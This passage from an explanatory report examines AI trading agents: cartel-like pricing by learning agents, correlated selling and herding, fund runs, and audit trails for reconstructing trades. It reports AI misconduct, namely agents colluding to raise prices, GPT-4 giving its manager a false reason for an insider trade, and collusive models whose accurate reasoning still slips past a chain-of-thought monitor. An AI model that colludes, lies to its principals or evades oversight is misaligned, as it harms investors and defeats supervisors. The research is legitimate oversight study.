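Reinforcement learning changed the agents' behavior in ways that depended on the rival they trained against. Small LLMs trained against copies of themselves learned fixed rules. In one Kyle market, a trained agent ordered exactly *v* and earned 15% more than competitive traders would, which matches what a cartel would earn. It ordered the same amount when it traded alone.

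Tran and Yu trained agents against scripted rivals in the pricing market, with more worrying results. Agents facing a rival that copied their last price learned never to undercut it, while agents facing a rival that often cheated learned to match its cuts. The agents were then paired with copies of themselves. In the main examples, prices and profits were practically the same for both kinds of pair, at twice their cost and about 1.5 times the competitive profit. Yet a 10% price cut was profitable against the first kind of agent and lost money against the second. As a by-product, training against a cheater had created an agent that could enforce a cartel with its own copies.

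The enforcement was fragile. It appeared in four of nine training runs, and price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable. Without help, none of the LLMs discovered the costly price war that would have deterred the cheating rival, because they hardly ever tried it. Tabular Q-learning programs discovered it in 49 of 50 runs, but they had 30 times as much experience.

These models had at most four billion parameters, far fewer than the ones firms would probably use. Tran and Yu did not test other companies' frontier models or agents with trading tools, and their one-period test could miss a strategy that punishes only repeated cheating. Their results show that a cartel-like profit is poor evidence of a cartel, but they don't rule out that LLM agents could form one. GPT-5.2's behaviour suggests that some newer models can at least retaliate.

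### The dispute over the word "collusion"

Dou and colleagues write that their programs collude "without agreement, communication, or intent". Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that this is a contradiction, because to collude means to have a secret agreement and the word also implies wrongdoing.

Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour and deliberately leave out intent, which the law usually stresses. Under their definition, traders are in a collusive equilibrium if they earn more than competition would allow and each could gain in the short term by deviating at the others' expense. Goldstein argues that regulators have looked for communication or intent because people find it hard to sustain collusion without them. If algorithms can sustain it without either, the absence of messages no longer shows that a market is competitive.

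Tran and Yu also drop the requirement of an agreement, but they require enforcement. By their standard, the low-noise traders colluded because they punished deviations, while the high-noise traders had merely failed to learn. This seems the most useful distinction. Economists have long studied cartels that hold together through price triggers without any explicit agreement, so Brown's objection to the word "collusion" is weak for the low-noise traders, but it is much stronger for the learning bias. The definition used by Dou and colleagues would even cover the small LLM that always ordered *v*, although it traded the same way when it had no rival to collude with.

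Other investors lose money in all of these cases, whatever they are called. But competition law generally requires an agreement, so the choice of word affects whether an authority can act. It also affects what the authority should try to change.

### Why the cause matters for the remedy

Banning messages between traders will not stop a cartel that they enforce by watching prices. The threat of retaliation has to become weaker or less reliable. In the low-noise experiments, hiding the last price from the programs ended the collusion, but a real market cannot hide its prices without losing much of its purpose. Adding traders is more practical. Dou and colleagues found that collusive gains shrank as the number of programs rose from four to nine.

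A learning bias calls for better training. A program that gives each new experience very little weight averages over more of its history, so it is less likely to abandon a good strategy after a few unlucky trades. Tran and Yu also removed the bias by updating the program's table for orders it had not placed, using what those orders would have earned. Fining the firm for punishing its rivals would be a mistake, because the program never punished them.

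Dou and colleagues tested whether competition would correct the bias by letting the programs choose how quickly they forgot past experience. The programs settled on forgetting quickly, which kept their learning poor and their joint profits high. A firm with a better algorithm can take profits from rivals that trade too cautiously, but the rivals then have to improve too, and all of them end up earning less.

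Fixed rules are probably the easiest to correct. A firm can test its agent with different amounts of noise trading or a different currency unit and see whether the agent adjusts. If agents have learned to avoid punishment but do not punish others, a single competitor can profit by undercutting them, and nothing in their behaviour will stop it. High prices are harder to disrupt when agents match price cuts, especially if several firms deploy the same model and its copies enforce high prices on one another.

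### What nobody has shown in live markets

All of these traders were simulated. No study has shown that AI trading agents in a live market are colluding in any of these senses, or measured what such collusion would cost other investors. Goldstein explains that market data has not settled the matter because researchers do not know which traders use which algorithms. Even if they did, they would see mostly prices and profits, and could not tell from those whether they were looking at an enforced cartel or a shared habit.

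The nearest field evidence is from outside finance, a study of German petrol stations that Dou and colleagues cite to support the claim that pricing algorithms can raise prices. Petrol stations post their prices where rivals can see them, but a trader has to infer a rival's order from a price that noise traders also move. Trading agents may therefore find collusion harder to sustain.

The simulated traders also had private information and faced only a few equally informed rivals. The agents that individuals now connect to their brokerage accounts probably have neither private information nor enough money to move prices much. A handful of large firms running similar agents in a thinly traded market would be closer to the simulations. Testing those firms' agents as Tran and Yu did would require copies of the agents and a realistic replica of their market. Without copies, researchers could look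 for occasions when one trader suddenly became more aggressive, and compare its rivals' behavior afterward with that of traders in a similar market where nobody did.

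## What happens when many agents react alike

Agents that run on the same model, read the same news or follow similar instructions can move a market together without colluding or even responding to one another. This is one form of correlated behaviour, in which many agents act alike at the same time for whatever reason. Herding is the narrower case in which traders copy others instead of using their own information. In the main experiment on herding, LLMs herded less than finance professionals. Central banks worry about correlated behaviour more broadly, including when no agent copies another.

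### How a weak correlation adds up

When 1,000 agents trade a share for unrelated reasons, most of the purchases and sales cancel out. Suppose each agent's order averages zero, with a standard deviation of one lot. The variance of all the orders added together (the square of their standard deviation) is:

total variance = *N*σ² × (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

*N* is the number of agents, σ² is the variance of one agent's order, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' orders. The formula adds the *N* variances, plus ρσ² for every agent paired with every other agent. With 1,000 agents there are 999,000 extra terms, so even a small ρ has a large effect.

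| Correlation between any two agents | Standard deviation of net orders, in lots |
|---|---|
| 0 | 32 |
| 0.01 | 105 |
| 0.1 | 318 |
| 1 | 1,000 |

Suppose each agent buys or sells one lot with equal probability. If the correlation between any two agents' choices is 0.1, they choose the same side 55% of the time instead of 50%, and someone comparing their trading records would need several hundred trades to notice. Yet across 1,000 agents, this correlation makes the typical imbalance between buying and selling ten times as large, raising it from about 32 lots to about 318. Doubling the number of agents to 2,000 raises the imbalance to about 45 lots if they are independent, but to about 634 if the correlation is 0.1.

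A shared model can produce such a correlation because the agents that use it share its tendencies. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) cites one study in which LLMs preferred the shares of large companies and tended to trade against the market, and another in which LLMs' price forecasts varied less than people's. An investor might welcome an adviser that makes fewer random errors, but random errors also help keep traders from all doing the same thing.

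Prompts can have a similar effect, as Nof1's trading contests showed. If thousands of customers copied one popular prompt into their brokerage assistants, the assistants would share its biases. Shared data affects even agents with different models and prompts, since one false headline may mislead many of them.

### How a fall in price feeds on itself

The formula treats the correlation as fixed, but the correlation can rise during a crisis because the price is itself shared data. Agents whose trades had little in common in the morning may all react to the same 3% fall in the afternoon.

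Suppose that each 1% fall in price leads agents to sell enough to push the price down by a further *g*%. An initial fall then grows to:

total fall = initial fall ÷ (1 − *g*)

If *g* is 0.5, an initial fall of 2% becomes 4%, and if *g* is 0.9, it becomes 20%. If *g* is 1 or more, the selling continues until new buyers arrive or something stops it, such as a circuit breaker (a rule that pauses trading after a large price move). If agents buy when the price falls, *g* is negative and the fall shrinks, so a *g* of −0.5 reduces a 2% fall to about 1.3%.

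Borrowing is one reason to sell into a falling market. A fund with $10 million of its own money and $40 million of loans, all invested in shares, loses $1 million if share prices fall by 2%. It then holds $49 million of shares against $9 million of its own money. To return to its original five-to-one ratio of shares to its own money, it must sell $4 million of shares, about 8% of what it holds. The sale may be sensible for the fund, but it lowers the price for every other fund in the same position.

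Loss limits can also make agents react alike. If several hundred agents managed funds with similar holdings and the same mandate never to lose more than 5% in a month, the funds would approach the limit together. Each agent would be following its instructions, and none would need to know that the others existed.

Market makers also affect *g*. If they widen their spreads or stop quoting, each sale moves the price further. When the price impact of each sale doubles, so does *g*. If *g* rises from 0.45 to 0.9, an initial 2% fall grows to 20% instead of 3.6%.

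The flash crash of 6 May 2010 shows that this kind of feedback doesn't require AI. According to the joint report by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a fund company used a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and then passed them rapidly among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The program sold faster as volume rose, although few investors were buying the contracts to hold. Prices began to recover after the exchange paused trading in the futures for five seconds. The order's contribution to the crash is still disputed.

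The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) gives a more recent example. Hedge funds that borrow heavily pursue similar strategies in many government bond markets. The Bank's market intelligence suggests that funds reducing their borrowing contributed to a rise in French government bond yields, and so to a fall in the bonds' prices. The effect on other markets, including UK government bonds, was limited. AI agents might add to the existing correlation among human investors, or reduce it if they behaved differently.

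### A herding test for finance professionals and LLMs

Hansen and Lee, economists at the US Federal Reserve, repeated a 2009 experiment in which Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino tested 32 finance professionals in London. The professionals traded in groups of eight. An asset was worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability, and its price started at 50. Each trader had one turn to buy, sell or do nothing, and received a private signal, white or blue, that pointed to the right value 70% of the time. Before learning which signal they had, the traders stated what they would do with each. This let the researchers see whether someone was ignoring the signal, a pattern called an information cascade. A cascade that follows the majority of earlier trades is herding, and one that goes against it is contrarian trading.

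In one version of the experiment, every trader is informed and the price fully reflects earlier trades. After two purchases, the price rises to about 84. A trader with a bad signal would then value the asset at 70 and should sell. Following one's own signal is always the best choice in this version, because the price already includes what the others know.

The other version gives traders a reason to herd. The price is set as if there were only a 15% chance that anything had happened to change the asset's value, so it reacts slowly and is about 58 after two purchases. A trader with a signal knows that something has happened and gives the earlier purchases more weight. Even with a bad signal, it should estimate the value at about 69 and buy. This herding is optimal because each trader gains by copying, but its trade no longer reveals its own signal.

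Hansen and Lee replaced the professionals with four LLMs: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. The agents received similar instructions and a record of past trades and their own earlier reasoning. The table shows the ranges across versions of the experiment, with the LLM results averaged over the four models.

| Behaviour | Finance professionals | LLM agents |
|---|---|---|
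| Bought on a good signal and sold on a bad one | 46–51% | 61–97% |
| Traded or stayed out regardless of the signal | About 20% | 0–9% |

The agents also made no outright errors, such as buying on a bad signal and selling on a good one, whereas the professionals made such errors in 3.4% of decisions in the version where the price fully reflected earlier trades. When agents did trade regardless of their signal, they mostly traded against the crowd, which would tend to lower *g*. The models differed considerably, though. In the same version, Claude 3.7 and Llama 3 usually traded on both signals, while Claude 3.5 and Nova Pro often traded on one signal and stayed out on the other.

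Hansen and Lee conclude that a market influenced by LLMs could have fewer bubbles caused by investors following the herd. But they define "rational" as following one's own signal, even where copying others would earn more. An agent that sold at 58 when its information implied a value of 69 would count as rational while giving up an expected profit of about 11. The agents' written reasoning showed that they gave too much weight to their own signals and too little to what other traders' choices revealed.

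A bank that deployed such an agent would probably try to correct this weakness. Hansen and Lee simulated the correction by telling the agents when, according to the theory, herding was profitable. The agents then traded regardless of their signals when that was profitable, but they still tended to avoid following the crowd. The low rate of herding therefore came partly from the original instructions, which a profit-seeking firm has reason to change.

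Even optimal herding can destabilise a market. Hansen and Lee give the example of customers withdrawing money from a bank that really is insolvent. The withdrawals are sensible and may impose useful discipline, but they can also force the bank to sell assets quickly and frighten customers of sound banks. More transparency can reduce mistaken herding, but it does less to reduce optimal herding unless somebody fixes the underlying weakness.

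Another variation used green for a good signal and red for a bad one, and the agents behaved much as before. When the researchers swapped the colours, very few decisions were rational. The models had apparently learned the human association of red with bad news and applied it despite clear instructions. Agents built on the same model might all make such a mistake together.

The experiment's main limitation as evidence about correlated behaviour is that every trader had a separate signal. With eight independent signals, each right 70% of the time, all eight are wrong about once in 15,000 rounds. If eight agents instead rely on one equally accurate news report, all of them are wrong 30% of the time. They would still count as rational because each would be following its own information. Low herding can therefore occur together with highly correlated orders.

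Hansen and Lee say they studied individual behaviour and did not try to model a realistic market, and they leave the danger of many firms using the same model to other researchers. The models they tested are also old. Newer ones might be better at combining their own signals with other traders' choices, and would then herd more often when herding is profitable.

Some simulated markets also support the hopeful view. Hansen and Lee describe one by Henning and colleagues in which LLM traders priced an asset close to its true worth. The traders knew the asset's expected dividends and the interest rate, so they could calculate its worth directly. Real investors have to estimate future dividends, and agents that use the same model may make the same mistake in their estimates.

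### A run on an investment fund

Investors can also destabilise a fund by withdrawing their money at the same time. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, compared Q-learning programs with LLMs as investors in a fund. Each investor chose whether to redeem its share early or wait for the fund's investment to mature.

Waiting is risky because early redemptions can hurt those who stay. Suppose ten investors have $100 each in a fund that will earn 10% if it can hold its assets to the end, but receives only 80 cents per dollar of assets it sells early. If nobody redeems, everyone ends up with $110. If three investors redeem at $100 each, the fund must sell $375 of assets to pay them. The remaining $625 grows to $687.50, or about $98 for each of the seven who stayed. An investor who expects two others to leave should stay, but one who expects three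 to leave should leave too. Everyone staying and everyone leaving are stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what the investors expect one another to do.

Anand and colleagues varied the investment's prospects, whether it could default, and whether investors knew the prospects or received only noisy private estimates.

| Situation | Q-learning investors | LLM investors |
|---|---|---|
| Prospects known, no default risk | All redeem below a cut-off and all stay above it | Agree when prospects are clearly good or bad, but split in between |
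| Default possible, with the same average return | Redeem too often, even when prospects are strong | Behave much as they do without default risk |
| Each investor has a noisy private estimate | Some keep redeeming, more than is efficient | Redeem below a common cut-off close to the theoretical one |

The Q-learning programs are too cautious because of the "hot stove effect", named after a person who, once burnt, avoids even a cold stove. Suppose staying in the fund pays $120 nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise, an average of $108, while redeeming always pays $100. A program whose table correctly values staying at $108 will stay. After one default, with a learning rate of 0.1, that value falls to $97.20, and the program begins to redeem. It then rarely learns that staying would usually have paid more. A similar learning bias made simulated traders hold back their orders, but here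 the bias causes a run. A default also hits everyone in the fund at once, so the programs are likely to become cautious together.

The LLM investors weighed the probabilities and were largely unaffected by default risk, but they were unpredictable when the outcome depended on what others would do. Some expected a run and redeemed, while others given the same prompt expected calm and stayed. A partial run is better for a fund manager than a complete one, but it is harder to prepare for if nobody can predict its size.

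Private estimates made the LLMs more consistent and helped them coordinate. An investor with an unfavorable estimate could infer that others probably had unfavorable estimates too, which gave the group a common basis for deciding. Among the Q-learning programs, the noise in these estimates made coordination harder by causing disagreement and reducing the rewards from staying.

Using the same model evidently does not guarantee identical choices, which weakens the simplest argument for alarm. But the correlation can matter even when it is not near 1, as the 1,000-agent example shows. The LLMs also reached the same decision when prospects were clearly bad, which is when mass redemptions would hurt a fund most. Economic theory predicts that human investors would make the same decision, so the agents may not worsen the outcome unless they act faster.

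### The central bankers' warnings

Before LLM trading agents were widely available, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, considered what might happen if trading firms adopted algorithms based on neural networks (*Monsters in the deep?*, 2024). Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* describes these "deep trading agents" as semi-autonomous systems that human traders might not fully understand. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2024), Hall feared that they could make markets less resilient and highly correlated, or learn that amplifying an outside shock was profitable.

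Hall proposed extensive training, tests in which many agents interact, and tightly monitored limits on risk and losses. Testing agents together makes sense because testing a single agent cannot show whether they react alike. Loss limits can protect each firm, but they can also make many firms sell at the same time.

In October 2025, Hall told a UK parliamentary committee that the Bank of England then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, though herding was a possible future risk (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). Members of parliament later accused the Bank of waiting to see what happened. The Bank disagreed, saying it was running scenario analysis and simulations, including tests for herding (Insurance Journal (2026), *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*). In June 2026, Breeden warned that trading agents could amplify volatility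 if they reacted in unison, and that they might require new regulation (Constantin (2026), *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*).

Hall returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in *Principals and Agents*, a speech to a workshop on quantitative finance. Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026).

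The Financial Policy Committee extended the concern beyond trading in its report two weeks later. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee examined how agents at different institutions might respond to similar information. The agents could move deposits and investments faster, leaving banks and supervisors less time to respond, even if every agent worked as intended. Savers who now leave money in a low-interest account out of habit might let agents choose for them, checking rates every hour. That would help the savers, but their bank could no longer rely on them to move money slowly in a crisis. The committee also cited recent incidents as evidence that both single agents and groups of interacting agents are hard to control, and warned that common technologies and providers are tying the financial system more closely together.

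The committee considers the use of agents in systemically important financial functions still limited. In a survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October 2026, 80% of respondents used agents to support decisions that people controlled, and 46% had agents that could act within defined restrictions. Another 22% reported "conditional autonomy" and only 2% broad autonomy, according to Business Quarter. These shares total more than 100%, so respondents could evidently report more than one kind of agent. The figures cover financial firms' activities in general, so they do not show how many agents trade, or with how much money.

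The warnings and the hopeful experiments are mostly compatible. Hansen and Lee found that LLMs were less likely to copy a crowd, while the central bankers fear that LLMs will act alike without copying one another. Neither side has measured how correlated AI agents' orders are in a live market, or how strongly the agents respond to a falling price. Until someone does, calculations like those above can show how much a given correlation or value of *g* would matter, but not what the actual values are.

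### Design choices that make the difference

The most important choice is probably what information to give each agent. If each agent has research that the others lack, its trades add new information to the price. Rational agents that all read the same headlines will trade alike. A principal who pays for separate research may therefore make the market a little more stable, but most of the benefit goes to others, so firms have little reason to pay for diversity for its own sake.

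Using different models also helps, within limits. Suppose 1,000 agents use one model and any two agents' orders have a correlation of 0.5. The standard deviation of net orders is then about 707 lots. Dividing the agents equally among ten unrelated models lowers it to about 225. But if shared news also creates a correlation of 0.1 between agents on different models, it rises to about 375. Several assistants built on one company's model would provide less diversity than their brand names suggest. Mixing models does not guarantee stability either, as the bubbles in *Machine Spirits* showed.

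The way an agent learns affects how it reacts to losses. Trial and error can teach a program to avoid a risk worth taking, while an LLM that reasons from stated probabilities may still take it. The LLMs' advantage could shrink in practice, because the fund experiment gave them the odds and a real investor has to estimate them. An LLM agent that keeps notes on its losses between sessions might also become overcautious, which the experiment did not test.

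The mandate matters most once prices are falling. An agent with spare cash and permission to buy can absorb other people's sales, while an agent with borrowed money and a strict loss limit may have to sell too, however well it reasons. Staggered limits would spread out the selling. If 1,000 funds must all sell after losing exactly 5%, a price drop that takes their losses from 4.9% to 5.1% triggers all of them. If their limits are spread evenly between 3% and 8%, the same drop triggers about 40. Supervisors who review each firm separately might instead push firms towards the same well-tested model and the same prudent limit, which would make each agent safer alone but their orders more correlated.

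## Reconstructing why one agent traded

When many agents sell at once, a supervisor can see the price fall but not whether the agents reacted to the same headline, used the same model or hit the same loss limit. To find out, someone has to work out why particular agents traded, and a firm has to do the same after its own agent loses money. Firms already keep an audit trail, time-stamped records of who ordered what and when, but these don't show why the agent traded. An LLM agent has no written rules that would explain the trade, so the reason has to come from other records.

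### What a reviewer needs

Ren and colleagues propose testing whether a reviewer can reconstruct a single decision from the records alone. The reviewer should be able to find the inputs, the stored information the agent retrieved, the tools it called, its output and anything a person did along the way. The survey lists ten kinds of record that help, shown here from the most to the least common in the research it covers.

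| Record | What a reviewer can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and confidence | Why the agent claims to have acted, and how sure it claims to be |
| Time-stamped inputs | Which data the decision used, where they came from and whether they had arrived in time |
| Model version and settings | Which model, prompt and settings were running |
| Messages between agents | Which agent passed a belief or task to which |
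| Evaluation over time | Whether past confidence and performance held up |
| State and memory | When a belief or position entered memory, and which decisions later used it |
| Link from order to intent | The purpose, mandate check and authorisation behind an order |
| Human intervention | Who approved, overrode or escalated an order, and why |
| External records | What an exchange, broker or blockchain recorded independently |
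| Replay on identical inputs | Whether the agent makes the same decision again |

The agent's inputs and memory show what it knew, and the order link and human approvals show whether it had authority to trade. Its reason for trading is harder to establish, because the only direct record of it is the agent's own explanation.

The survey ranks evidence from weakest to strongest, much as an auditor would: the agent's account of its reasoning; internal records, such as logs of orders and tool calls; rerunning or stress-testing the decision; inspecting the inside of the model; and confirmation from an exchange, broker or blockchain. The rank depends on whether somebody observed the fact directly, whether anyone tested it, and whether the agent could have altered the record. A log that the agent can rewrite afterwards therefore counts as its own account, however detailed it is.

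The most reliable records of a trade often don't show why the agent made it. A broker's statement shows how many shares an agent bought, but it can't show that a headline caused the purchase. To establish a cause, a reviewer has to combine weaker evidence from several sources. Ren and colleagues therefore want at least one source outside the agent's control for every stage of a trade, from the data the agent receives to the order it sends.

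### From a false headline to a loss

The survey illustrates this with an invented trade in shares of the chipmaker NVIDIA (NVDA). On Day 1, an altered headline, "NVDA upgraded", reaches an agent's news feed, and the agent stores the belief that the company's outlook is positive. It buys 2,000 shares on Day 3 and orders another 1,000 on Day 5. On Day 9, a loss prompts a review.

| Step | The agent's account | Other records |
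|---|---|---|
| Day 1: headline arrives | NVIDIA received an upgrade | The original news source carried no such headline |
| Day 1: belief stored | The outlook is positive | The memory log links the belief to that headline |
| Day 3: first purchase | "Upgrade signals upside", with 90% confidence | The agent had read the stored belief; its past calls at 90% confidence were right 60% of the time |
| Day 5: second order | The same reason and confidence | The agent read the belief again; the order passed its mandate check and the desk head approved it |
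| Day 5: shares received | The fund holds 3,000 shares | The broker filled only 800 of the 1,000, so the fund holds 2,800 |

The reviewer starts from the loss and traces it back to the holding, the two orders, the belief behind them, and the headline that led to the belief. Checking the headline against the original source shows that the upgrade never happened. The agent's explanation couldn't reveal this, even though it was accurate about what the agent had relied on.

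The reviewer also has to trace the belief forwards to every decision that used it. Here that means both purchases, but not a bond trade on Day 4, which had nothing to do with NVIDIA. The firm can then withdraw the belief and correct its books. Without a log of what the agent read from memory, the firm would have to treat everything the agent did after Day 1 as suspect.

The Day 5 order was properly authorised but rested on false news. The value of the desk head's approval as evidence depends on what the desk head saw. If the approval screen showed only "upgrade signals upside", the desk head could hardly have spotted the problem, so a firm should record what it showed the approver as well as the decision. The firm also needs to know that the approved order is the one that reached the market. Gong, Samawi and Medda tested a design in which the control software issues a one-time token for the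 exact trade it has checked, and the design rejected every unauthorised action in the test.

The 200-share gap was unrelated to the headline, but if the agent had tried to sell all 3,000 shares, it would have sold 200 that the fund didn't own. Comparing the agent's book with the broker's records on Day 5 would have caught the error four days before the loss.

A firm should review a sample of profitable trades as well as losing ones, because reviewing only losses would miss many compromised trades. In an experiment that Ren and colleagues describe, attacks on teams of trading agents often changed their decisions, but the median financial loss from a successful attack was zero.

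### Why written reasoning is weak evidence

GPT-4 gave its manager a false reason for an insider trade, but an explanation can also be wrong without any deception. In one study in the survey, models classified financial data and stated which inputs had mattered most, but their statements differed from a separate measurement of each input's influence. Models' stated confidence is also unreliable. When researchers scored frontier models on prediction-market questions that were settled after the models' training, every model was overconfident, and extra reasoning made the overconfidence worse.

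Training can further weaken the connection between an agent's stated reasons and its trades. Some trading models are trained through reinforcement learning to write an investment thesis and then trade on it, and they receive more reward when the trades do well. The reward shapes both the thesis and the trade, so the model partly learns to write whatever text happened to accompany profitable decisions.

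An agent's written reasoning can be accurate and still fail to expose misconduct. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) had nine LLMs set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds, then repeated the experiment with three firms and eight of the models. Each agent saw the previous prices and its own profit, and wrote out its reasoning before choosing a price. With two firms and a unit cost of 1, competition would produce a price of about 1.47, and a cartel would charge about 1.92.

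Lee and Park listed the influences on price that each agent described, such as a rival's last price. They compared this list with the influences that statistical tests found in the actual prices and sales, and scored the match from 0 to 1. They also checked whether agents whose reasoning sounded cooperative priced cooperatively. They measured collusion with a profit score, with 0 for competitive profits and 1 for cartel profits.

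| Model | Profit score, two firms | Profit score, three firms | Match between stated and actual influences, two firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.89 |

The other five models priced below the competitive level. GPT-5 described the influences on its prices more accurately than any other model, yet its profits were well above the competitive level. A monitor that checked only for mismatches between reasoning and behaviour would have ranked GPT-5 among the least suspicious models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most collusive model, was less accurate than most about what influenced its prices, but it openly stated its cooperative intentions and acted on them.

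The claim in the paper's subtitle that monitoring a model's reasoning "cannot detect collusion" is too strong, because someone reading Sonnet's reasoning for signs of cooperation would have found them. The results do show that accurate reasoning does not guarantee good conduct, and Lee and Park conclude that supervisors should mainly audit the prices themselves. But the profit score is also imperfect, since Tran and Yu showed that high profits can come from a fixed habit as well as from a cartel. All the firms in a market were identical and used the same model. The three-firm market was run only six times per model, and the results varied widely between runs.

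The record of an agent's reasoning is becoming less complete. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found in December 2026 that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, maths problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was problems that take such a student about six minutes.

An agent's written reasoning is still useful, though more as a lead than as proof. In the NVIDIA example, the phrase "upgrade signals upside" gave the reviewer a reason to look for an upgrade. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that reading a model's reasoning misses some misbehaviour but is still worth doing, and that developers should take care to preserve its usefulness.

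### Finding the step that went wrong

Many trading systems divide the work among several agents, such as an analyst, a trader and a risk manager. An error by one can show up in another's decision, so a reviewer has to work out which agent went wrong and when.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether an LLM could identify the agent and step responsible for a failure. They collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems answering general questions, none of them about trading. Three experts marked the decisive error in each failure, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed. The researchers then tested whether GPT-4o picked out the same agent and step.

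The best method for identifying the responsible agent gave GPT-4o the whole log at once and was right 53.5% of the time. The best method for finding the decisive step showed it the log one step at a time until it flagged a mistake, and was right only 14.2% of the time. Random guessing would have averaged about 21% for the agent and 12% for the step. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, every method's accuracy in finding the exact step was close to zero. The methods were more useful across many failures of one system, where all three correctly identified the agent that caused the most of them.

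The experts also found it hard. They spent about 84 hours on the 184 failures, or 27 minutes each, and were initially unsure of between 15% and 30% of their answers. The difficulty may come partly from looking for a single decisive step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites researchers who argue that there often isn't one. In the NVIDIA case, a check on the news feed, a more cautious agent or a more curious desk head could each have prevented the loss. Choosing the earliest mistake gives a firm a place to start repairs but doesn't establish who was to blame.

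Newer systems do better than GPT-4o did. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Liao, Zhai and colleagues first map how information passes from step to step, then ask whether fixing each suspect step would have prevented the failure. Their method beat the previous best accuracy in finding the faulty step by 3.45 and 4.40 percentage points on the two parts of Zhang and colleagues' test set. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) reports that, on a more recent test, finding the fault is nearly solved when only one agent is involved.

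Trading adds a difficulty that these tests leave out. A wrong answer to a factual question is plainly a failure, but a sensible trade can lose money and a reckless one can make a profit. A reviewer who asks which correction would have avoided the loss may blame a step that was reasonable at the time.

### Running the decision again

A reviewer can test an explanation by rerunning the agent on the same inputs. In a study that Ren and colleagues describe, a researcher did this more than 4,700 times across three finance tasks. Models with 7 to 20 billion parameters were almost perfectly repeatable, but they were right only 20 to 42% of the time. Frontier models were less consistent, in some cases repeating only about half of their decisions. So a different decision on one rerun doesn't by itself show that the records are wrong.

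Many reruns are more informative than one. Ren and colleagues suggest rerunning the Day 5 decision with and without the headline. Suppose the agent buys in 17 of 20 runs with the headline and in 5 of 20 without it. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap, so the headline very probably made the purchase more likely. At those rates, a reviewer who ran each version only once would fail to see the agent buy with the headline and not buy without it about 36% of the time. The runs without the headline must also leave out the stored belief, which contains the same false news. Even many reruns show only what the agent tends to do in that situation, which may differ from what happened on Day 5.

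The rerun also has to use the same model. If the supplier has updated it without notice since the trade, the reviewer can't tell whether a different decision came from chance, an altered input or an altered model. Recording the version helps only while that version is available. A firm could require its supplier to preserve old versions, or run a model whose weights it holds. It could also rerun a fixed set of past decisions every week, so that a sudden shift in the answers reveals an unannounced update.

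Replacing a retired model with a newer one risks look-ahead bias, as in a backtest, because the newer model may have been trained on data from after the trade. Even for the original model, the supplier's stated training cutoff is an unreliable guide to how recent its knowledge was. One audit in the survey tested six models from 2026 and found that their knowledge ended three to six months earlier than their suppliers stated.

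### The cost and privacy of keeping records

Storing the text is cheap. An agent that makes one decision a minute through a US trading day makes 390 a day. If each decision involves 200 kilobytes of prompts, data and reasoning, a year's records take up about 20 gigabytes. Rerunning decisions costs much more. Repeating every decision 20 times would multiply the cost of running the model by 21, while repeating a random 1% of them 20 times would add about 20%. Reviewers' time is even more limited. If each decision took as long to review as one of the failures that Zhang and colleagues had experts label, reviewing a single day's decisions would take about 180 hours.

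Privacy is a harder problem. A complete record of an agent that manages someone's savings would include that person's holdings and instructions, and perhaps emails or tax documents the agent read. A fund's records would reveal its strategy. The records are also split when customers connect their own assistants to a brokerage account. The broker has the orders, while the customer or the AI company has the prompts and reasoning, so neither side can reconstruct the trade alone.

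Existing rules only partly settle what a firm must keep. US brokers that store records electronically must either use storage that nobody can overwrite or keep an audit trail that lets them recreate any altered or deleted record. The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, kept for at least six months, but algorithmic trading isn't on its list of high-risk uses. According to Ren and colleagues, neither rule specifies whether an agent's prompts, retrieved information, memory changes and reasoning count as records.

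Permanent storage protects evidence from tampering, but it also makes personal data hard to delete. A firm could keep the sensitive text in a restricted store and put only a digital fingerprint of it in the permanent log. If anyone later changed the text, it would no longer match the fingerprint. The firm could delete the text when it had to, though a reviewer would then know only that some text had existed.

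### What existing systems record

Ren and colleagues checked whether each study in the survey recorded five things: time-stamped inputs, reasoning, a link from each order to its intent, the model version and settings, and human intervention. No study recorded more than three. Alpha Arena, a trading contest with real money, recorded the inputs, the reasoning and the link between orders and intent. The checklist is more lenient than the survey's own test because it leaves out tool calls and the information the agent retrieved from memory.

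These findings are provisional. One person did the coding, often from summaries of the studies. The survey covers only published research, and banks' private systems may keep better records. Researchers testing whether an agent makes money have little reason to record who approved each order. Still, a firm that copied a published design probably could not fully explain a disputed trade.

### An AI agent as auditor

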